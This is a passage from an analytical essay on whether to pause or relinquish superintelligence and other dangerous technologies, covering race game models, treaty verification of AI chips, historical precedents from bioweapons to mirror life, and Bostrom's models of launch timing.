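In the first setting, evenly matched states will race if they think catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption". They call the range between 1.6 and 8.9 "Trust", where both racing and pausing are stable, as in the simpler game with a high risk. Above 8.9 is "Safe Harmony", where each state pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be confident that racing would win. A smaller prize for winning also makes pausing more attractive.

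The fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. If σ is 0.1 and the leader would win an equal contest 95% of the time, it does best to pause even if its rival races. But the rival does best to race unless C is at least 3.9, because it can overtake only if the leader is cautious. The trailing state is therefore the one that needs convincing, although American critics of a moratorium usually worry about what the leader would lose.

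A threshold of 8.9 does not seem high if the catastrophe is human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as supremacy is good should want to pause even while a rival races, which was never sensible in the simpler game. The difference arises because a state that pauses alone in this model still has an 18% chance of winning, and its superintelligence would then be perfectly safe. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds a superintelligence, at no risk. The model therefore describes a temporary halt that completely solves the safety problem, not a permanent ban. A pause that left some of the danger in place would be less attractive than these figures suggest.

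The results also depend on the 15% risk assigned to racing. At 5%, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between level states in the first setting would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but think governments increasingly see the danger. They point to opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This is only modest evidence that governments would accept a moratorium, because they sacrifice far less by signing a declaration or opening an institute than by giving up a lead in AI.

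They list several other simplifications. Their states choose only once, whereas real ones could pause now and race later. A country that loses might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger. They expect that more than two competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They also treat each state as a single mind, although a governing party facing an election within four years may care more about the economy next year than about a catastrophe in ten. These complications mostly make a moratorium look harder than it does in the model. The model does show that the prisoner's dilemma is only one possible description of the race, and that anyone who relies on it has to assume that catastrophe is unlikely or not much worse than losing.

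### Promises that a winner could break

The size of the winner's advantage depends partly on what the loser expects the winner to do. In a February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage over them. They call this strategy restraint. They are not sure that such an advantage is technically possible, but fear of one might lead a rival to start a war to prevent it. The simple game leaves out this choice because its players can only race or hold.

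Promises of restraint face two main problems. A promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when a penalty that now looks large may seem trivial. Intentions also change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

These problems rule out some obvious ways of showing good faith. Spending a lot of money does not prove that a government is sincere, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend just as much. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is ready to dominate everyone else. Public promises are little better, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a sufficiently powerful country may not care what other countries think.

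Patell and Guest think a material penalty is more promising. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. It might also be rich enough not to miss them, so Patell and Guest suggest handing over prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. A country could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but adversaries would need to be sure that nobody could fool the sensors or secretly build ordinary weapons.

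Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of American supremacy and hostility. It would be easier with a rival that was unsure of both, because some reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a stable mutual pause, so even partial reassurance could help a moratorium. Reassurance could also hinder one, because a leader that no longer fears a preventive attack has one less reason to stop. Patell and Guest present restraint as an alternative to giving up superintelligence, rather than a step towards giving it up.

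A moratorium has the same problem, since the government that signs it cannot guarantee what its successors will do. Inspectors can still check whether a country is training a large AI model this month, even though they cannot check what it intends to do over the next decade.

### What inspectors would have to detect

Inspection can remove the incentive to break a mutual halt, even if there is no danger of catastrophe. Suppose a country secretly breaks the halt, and its rival has a probability p of discovering this early enough to catch up. The country gets 4 if it succeeds and 1 if its rival joins the race, an average of 4 − 3p. If p is more than one in three, this is less than the 3 it would get by keeping to the halt. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, as long as they catch enough of them in time.

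For AI, they would have to find three kinds of violation, the first of which is hidden chips. Scher and colleagues explain that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, not on their share of the total. A country that declares 99% of its ten million chips still has 100,000 undeclared, enough for a very large training run. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

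The second is forbidden use of chips that inspectors know about. A data centre may legally run existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish that from training new ones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, because methods of checking chips remotely are at an early stage and an owner could refuse to update a chip's software. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would mean fewer inspections.

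Forbidden research is the hardest of the three to detect, because a better algorithm can exist in a notebook or in someone's head. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and inspections of permitted training runs. Inspectors would check that the runs used only methods from an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would be indirect evidence of secret research.

Patell and Guest similarly argue that for any promise about AI, rivals must be able to verify both that the systems they know about are harmless and that no others exist. The second is harder because inspectors can examine a known system directly, but they can only look for hidden ones by ruling out places where someone could have built them, and they can never finish that search.

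At present, few places can build the most capable AI, because it needs thousands of specialised chips. So few companies make these chips that inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Genetics, one of the technologies Joy warned about, would be harder to monitor, because ordinary laboratories all over the world have the equipment and a virus copies itself. Replicating nanomachines would also copy themselves once somebody had built the first one.

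However, the draft treaty would let countries keep their existing chips, so a government that left could start training AI at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Other countries would then have much longer to respond to a withdrawal, but everyone would lose the use of current AI. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips as a compromise.

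Inspections could also make a race more tempting. Roussel and colleagues note that in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams that knew too much about each other's progress were more likely to neglect safety. If an inspection revealed that a rival was only a month behind, the leader might be more alarmed than if it knew nothing. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country is obeying the rules and, as far as possible, keep what they learn about its abilities secret.

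Better algorithms threaten the whole system by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If they keep cutting it to a third each year, then in about six years a training run that takes 10,000 chips today will fit on 16, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A run that takes 100,000 chips today will fit on 16 in about eight years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is almost two years of progress at that rate.

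If the treaty's limits on research failed to slow this progress, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Kurzweil's argument about totalitarianism would then apply to AI as fully as it does to pathogens, and governments would have to choose between policing private computers and abandoning the ban.

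## What happened when technologies were restricted or given up?

Governments and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies before, with very mixed results. The precedent Joy most admired was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large program to develop them after signing a treaty that banned them.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its research to defence and destroy its stocks. The country had spent more than 25 years on these weapons, but it had little reason to keep them. The weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from American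 research how to threaten a superpower.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends largely on how its owner intends to use it. The convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

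The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

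None of those employees exposed the programme for well over a decade, and Pasechnik had to leave the country to do it. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on whistleblowers, as Joy's did and the draft treaty on superintelligence partly does. Ken Alibek, who defected later, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. Inspectors might have corrected that belief. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected their draft because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets, the kind of resistance Joy had expected.

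As far as anyone knows, the American renunciation has held for 57 years. It has lasted because the United States did not want the weapons much, so it is weak evidence of whether a government would give up something it considered decisive.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments did consider them decisive. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began, and refused to give up its veto. Neither side would risk going first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

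Halting work on superintelligence before anyone has built one would avoid part of this problem. No country would have to surrender a finished weapon while its rivals were allowed to wait, though the leading country would still have to give up its lead.

Later agreements were narrower. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so those continued. All three kept to the ban, but France and China did not sign it, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions has never taken effect, but testing has still fallen greatly. North Korea was the only country to announce a test between 1999 and 2025, while Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on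 Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) counts more than 2,000 atmospheric and underground tests since 1945.

Max More was too pessimistic when he wrote that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them now. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Given today's nine nuclear states, roughly three quarters of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. South Africa dismantled bombs it had built.

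Many of the countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and most of them accepted inspections under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty. The inspections did not stop every weapons programme. Iraq hid one in the 1980s while it was a party to the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Limits on existing arsenals have been less durable. The New START treaty restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted in a report on calls for a replacement.

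### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known voluntary pause began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire new resistance to antibiotics, make toxins or carry genes from cancer viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that required stricter containment for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments.

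Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Researchers wanted to be first with important results, but hardly anyone was making money from the technique, and the field was small enough for colleagues to notice a violation. Compliance became harder once there was more to gain. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, admitted using a piece of carrier DNA before the government had certified it. The authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

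Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop briefly while they work out how to continue, but it does little to support permanent relinquishment, which nobody there proposed for the field as a whole.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of eggs or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. By 2018 many countries had banned its use in pregnancy, and scientific bodies had called it irresponsible. That November the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited, aiming to protect them from HIV. A third child was born from the same experiment. No inspector had caught him, and several foreign scientists who knew something of his plans had not stopped him. China imprisoned him for three years, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts.

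The punishment seems to have helped, since nobody has announced another such birth. But the incentive to edit embryos is growing. Undark (2026) names three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that hope to edit embryos and perhaps use them in pregnancies. According to Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos*, Preventive's backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The US Food and Drug Administration cannot review trials of embryo editing, and USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has looked for places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder says the company is still doing preclinical research.

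Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie soon had another company, Origin Genomics. According to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, the company aims to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Researchers at Columbia University have also edited human embryos, though they call clinical use premature. An outside engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* objects that the embryos carried no harmful mutation for the editing to fix.

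In May 2025 three organisations that promote cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news of the startups. Their members mostly work on treatments whose effects are not inherited, so a moratorium would have little effect on them, but a scandal could harm them badly.

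*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also calls for at least ten years without embryo editing, citing unproven safety, ethical problems and a lack of medical need. The lack of medical need probably explains much of the restraint so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A company that offered to make children taller or cleverer would have a much larger market.

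### Mirror life

Mirror life is a rare case of scientists trying to give up a technology before anyone could build it. Natural proteins use "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA uses "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules. Two chemists warned in 1992 that an escaped mirror organism would resist attack from normal life, but funders in the United States, China and Europe later paid for work towards making one.

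In December 2024, 38 scientists published a much fuller warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that mirror bacteria could evade many immune defences because these recognise other molecules partly by their shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could still feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. They might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world, and no treatment could reach every affected species. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

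Some of the signatories were giving up their own ambitions. McCarty and Moorhouse point out in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life. Their loss was real but small compared with closing an industry, because the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and drug developers can make useful mirror molecules by chemistry alone. Adamala and colleagues would leave that chemistry unrestricted. They would stop research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins, and consider monitoring purchases of the ingredients. This is a form of fine-grained relinquishment that sets the limit several steps before the dangerous product.

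Scientists responded quickly. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Think Global Health reports that, to the best of its contributors' knowledge, all research with that goal has stopped. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it. In February 2026 American and Chinese arms-control organisations declared in a joint statement published by NTI (2026) that mirror organisms "should never be created". The next month the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended putting international safeguards in place well before the technology becomes possible. The British government has since promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

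Binding rules have come more slowly. A UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of one more than a year after the warning. In it, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed, because a ban on research that directly aims at mirror life seemed "a simple ask". Governments had not managed this even for an organism that nobody can build and hardly anybody wants, which is not a good sign for harder cases.

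The harder dispute is about how early to stop. Every cell needs ribosomes, which assemble its proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider it a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, said in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the limit should not be set just short of disaster, because even a slight violation would then put the world at risk. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he also has a reason not to want the limit set too early.

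Not everyone accepts the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told the same magazine that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test both claims without building anything alive. The scientists will have given up little if Perrin is right, but their restraint will have to last a long time if he is wrong. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still puts the technology 10 to 30 years away, but more people will be able to attempt it as the parts become cheaper. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which could eventually help inspectors.

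### Two attempts to survey restraint

These five cases are famous or recent, which makes them a poor sample. The research group AI Impacts looked for others more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. Researchers collect possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the following estimates for them.

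| Technology | Value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

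AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms can be very powerful, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrived. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until opposition and regulation from about 1970 reduced the number built and therefore the opportunities to learn from building them.

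Scientists have particular influence while a field is young, and that influence can either restrain the field or advance it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

AI Impacts thinks the best reason to doubt its own examples is that most of the value would have gone to society rather than to the people who made the decisions. With geoengineering, for example, a company could not charge everyone who benefited from cooler weather, but I would give the doubt only limited weight in that case.

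AI Impacts estimates the cost at $1–10 billion a year, so a country that received only 1% of the benefits would still get back about ten times what it spent. Fear of side effects and of other countries' reactions must have mattered too.

Maas searched more widely and later counted about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many still need proper investigation. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, weather control in war, nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The reasons include treaties, fear of accidents, cost and bureaucratic quarrels. Moral concern, public pressure or treaty commitments seem to have been decisive in only a few cases. Maas concludes that the record is imperfect but better than a theory of pure self-interest would predict.

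### Why the cases are hard to count

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been because they forget the weapons that nobody built. Some decisions not to build them left no public record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have continued it.

There are also biases in the other direction. Anyone who searches for abandoned technologies will find some, but a list of them doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. Restraint is normal if people resisted 160 temptations out of 200, but very rare if they resisted 160 out of 16,000. Some of the technologies listed were also not very tempting. Teller's giant bomb would have added almost nothing to an arsenal that could already destroy every large city. Maas says the electric cars of the 1900s lost out partly because petrol cars seemed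 more masculine, but they also had a short range.

Secret violations make the record look better than it is. In 1985, a survey like this one could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone, so the absence of such failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

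### How much the cases say about AI

Cases with weak commercial incentives are still relevant to AI. They show that scientists can agree on a limit, that funders can enforce it, and that a technology is not always developed just because it is possible. But they do not show that companies would give up large profits. AI Impacts compared the trillions at stake in its cases with annual AI funding of around $100 billion, but companies now spend several times that much and expect to keep much of what they earn. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later, far sooner than the builder of a nuclear plant.

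Maas wanted readers to be less pessimistic, but also found that AI lacks several features that had made restraint easier. The abandoned technologies often needed years of work before they could make money, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. AI makes money at every stage and has many developers. Public opinion is the feature most likely to change, since accidents such as Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power.

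Nuclear weapons are the most useful comparison because countries had a strong incentive to build them and most still held back. But if critics of superintelligence are right about the danger, restraint by three quarters of countries would not be enough, because the remaining quarter could still build it. AI Impacts makes a similar point by contrasting AI with nuclear power. Twice as many nuclear plants mean roughly twice the risk, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

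### Conditions for lasting restraint

| Restraint | Incentive to continue | Check on compliance | Known violation | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weak for the United States | No inspectorate | Large Soviet programme | American renunciation since 1969 |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Strong | Detection from a distance | None by the three original members | Since 1963 |
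| Spread of nuclear weapons | Strong for some countries | Inspections and intelligence | Iraq and North Korea, among others | Since 1970, with exceptions |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific rivalry, little money | Colleagues | None known | About seven months, then safety rules |
| Heritable genome editing | Moderate and growing | Law and ethics committees | He Jiankui | No other announced births |
| Mirror life | Weak | Funders and colleagues | None known | Since late 2024 |

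Restraint was easiest to sustain when people had another way to get what they wanted. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept its nuclear deterrent, and many of its allies went without nuclear weapons because they had American protection. Parents can have embryos tested for inherited diseases instead of having them edited, and drug developers can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. For AI, the equivalent would be specialised systems that provided most of the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, but nobody knows whether they could.

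Where the incentive to pursue a technology stayed strong, the ability to detect violations mattered more. The 1963 test ban covered only the nuclear explosions that other countries could observe, and it outlasted the Soviet Union, one of its three original members. The Biological Weapons Convention covered far more but included almost no means of checking compliance. For now, this favours limits on large data centres, which are easier to detect, over limits on research.

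It also helped that scientists gave up mirror life before anyone had built a company around it, whereas AI already supports many companies and careers. But even an early agreement has to be maintained. The consensus against editing embryos came under commercial pressure within seven years of the first births of edited children, and any agreement on mirror life may have to last for decades after the technology becomes possible.

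## Would giving up these technologies cost more than it saves?

Scientists lost little by giving up mirror life, but people would lose far more by giving up genetic engineering or advanced AI. Kurzweil asked in 2000 whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that work on all bioengineered treatments was over because somebody might one day misuse the same technology. He also pointed out that a couple of centuries ago about 99% of people lived short, poor lives in which one common misfortune could be disastrous, and that many people still do.

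Kurzweil's appeal on behalf of cancer patients is strong against broad relinquishment. If the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA had become permanent, diabetics would never have had human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which was already in use when he wrote. But Joy did not ask for an end to all such treatments. His main worry about genetics was an engineered plague, and he thought golden rice, which is engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed carefully. The appeal also gets some of its force because cancer patients are alive now and can speak for themselves, while the victims of a future plague, who would be just as real, cannot.

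### Death as a continuing catastrophe

Max More of the Extropy Institute wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and complained that crowds protest against genetically modified crops but never demonstrate for faster anti-ageing research. In his view, anyone who holds back technologies that might end ageing is complicit in the deaths that follow.

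More is right that people get used to deaths they consider inevitable, but "extinction" is a misleading word for those deaths. When people die one at a time, they leave behind children, friends and unfinished work that others can take up. If everyone died at once, all of that would end too. Someone could agree with More about how bad each death is and still think extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths.

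He also argued that survival is not the highest value, and called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. He cited Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who says that cautious people ask how man can be preserved, while he alone asks how man can be overcome. This is a respectable reason for people to risk their own lives, as explorers and test pilots have done, but a much weaker one for risking the lives of people who would rather be safe.

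Joy replied to the promise of longer lives by saying that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". The strongest version of this reply is about consent. A mountaineer may accept a 10% chance of dying on a climb, but may not start an avalanche that gives everyone in the valley the same chance of dying. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to recent work by Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström applies this argument to superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a prohibition, but he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before creating superintelligence.

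A defender of faster progress can answer that dying patients have not consented to a ban either. Both policies impose something on people who object, so consent alone cannot decide between them. The objection also depends on the common moral view that putting people in new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. People who reject that view, as More seems to, will consider a preventable death from old age as bad as a death caused by a machine.

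### Disarming the responsible

More also objected to relinquishment on grounds that do not depend on how anyone values long life. He considered the chance of successful global relinquishment "practically zero", and thought that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people while leaving powerful tools to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". If he was right, attempting relinquishment would make the world more dangerous.

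Some invented numbers make it possible to test this. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if development continues, 1% if a ban holds, and 15% if governments try a ban and it fails. If the ban has a probability q of holding, trying it lowers the total risk when

q × 1% + (1 − q) × 15% < 10%

which is true when q is more than 5/14, or about 36%. At lower odds More is right, and the attempt does more harm than good. In general, if c is the risk when development continues, h the risk when a ban holds and f the risk when it fails, the ban must have a chance of holding of more than

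(f − c) / (f − h)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of holding that a ban needs |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 36% |
| Continuing carries a 5% risk | 71% |
| Continuing carries a 14% risk | 7% |
| A ban that holds leaves a 5% risk | 50% |
| A failed ban carries an 11% risk | 10% |
| A failed ban carries a 30% risk | 69% |

More and Joy disagree mainly about what to put into this formula. Joy thought the risk of continuing was high and called verification a difficult problem, "but not an unsolvable one". More thought a ban had almost no chance of holding and that a failed ban would be much worse than no ban. If the original numbers were right, even someone who shared all of Joy's values should oppose a ban with a 10% chance of holding.

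The risk after a failed ban deserves the most attention, because attempting a ban can raise the total risk only if failure would leave the world worse off than before. How much worse depends on the technology. With engineered pathogens, a ban that stopped vaccine research would disarm responsible people, as More feared, but a ban on making diseases more contagious would leave most defensive work alone. His objection also applies to AI that people might misuse, since defenders could need AI as good as the attackers'. It applies less well to a superintelligence that nobody can control, because having one of your own would be no protection. Even so, a ban that stopped only careful developers would leave the work to careless ones.

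The formula leaves out the benefits that people lose if a ban succeeds. They can be included by treating the loss as equivalent to some extra risk, b. The required chance then becomes

(f − c) / (f − h − b)

With the original numbers, a loss as bad as 4 percentage points of risk raises the threshold from 36% to 50%. At 9 points, the ban would have to be certain to hold, and beyond that no ban is worth trying, however likely it is to succeed. More suspected that he and Joy differed about basic values as well as facts, and he would presumably put this loss, b, much higher than Joy would.

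### What a delay costs if future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling other star systems, assuming humanity eventually does so. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

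This looks like a powerful argument for More's side, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last a billion years and that every year of it would be equally good. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth at least 1% of that future, which equals

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

of delay. Since galaxies last for billions of years, the true figure is even higher. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a utilitarian who counts future lives equally should care about safety almost to the exclusion of speed.

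This argument supports a long moratorium much better than permanent relinquishment. If settling other stars requires the banned technology, a permanent ban would lose the same future that extinction would. The argument also doesn't support a moratorium that is likely to fail, because a rise in risk from 10% to 15% would outweigh any benefit of speed.

Many people do not accept that failing to create future lives is a loss. Bostrom therefore also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, if none of them will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten each living person's life by an average of perhaps 40 years. He considered that a very large disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease.

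The calculation changes again if some people now alive might live for an extremely long time. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. Extinction would then deprive living people of many more years, but delay could too, because they might die of old age before the technology arrived. On this view, people must balance the two risks.

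### When should people launch a superintelligence?

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantified that tradeoff. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more usual comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which gives some idea of the scale of More's "serial extinction". If a technology could have prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about as many expected deaths as an 8% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive.

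Bostrom's first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never doing so. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With a successful superintelligence, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and so could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

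(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

His second model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines. Waiting saves some people from a failed launch, but others die before it happens. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

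(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and launch immediately if it is already lower. The table gives the waiting times.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |
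| *Risk at which to launch* | *69%* | *19%* | *3%* |

Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years for the 95% risk in the first column, but a reader who rebuilt the model corrected this to 31.4 years. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and fairly slow progress in safety, because people soon have most of the benefit of waiting if safety improves quickly, and gain little for each year of deaths if it improves very slowly.

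The bottom row shows how extreme the assumptions are, because someone who followed the first column would launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom accepts that most people value a year in the distant future less than one of the next few. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, and the 40 expected today are worth 18. The highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching then drops from 97% to 44%, but rises to 72% if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today.

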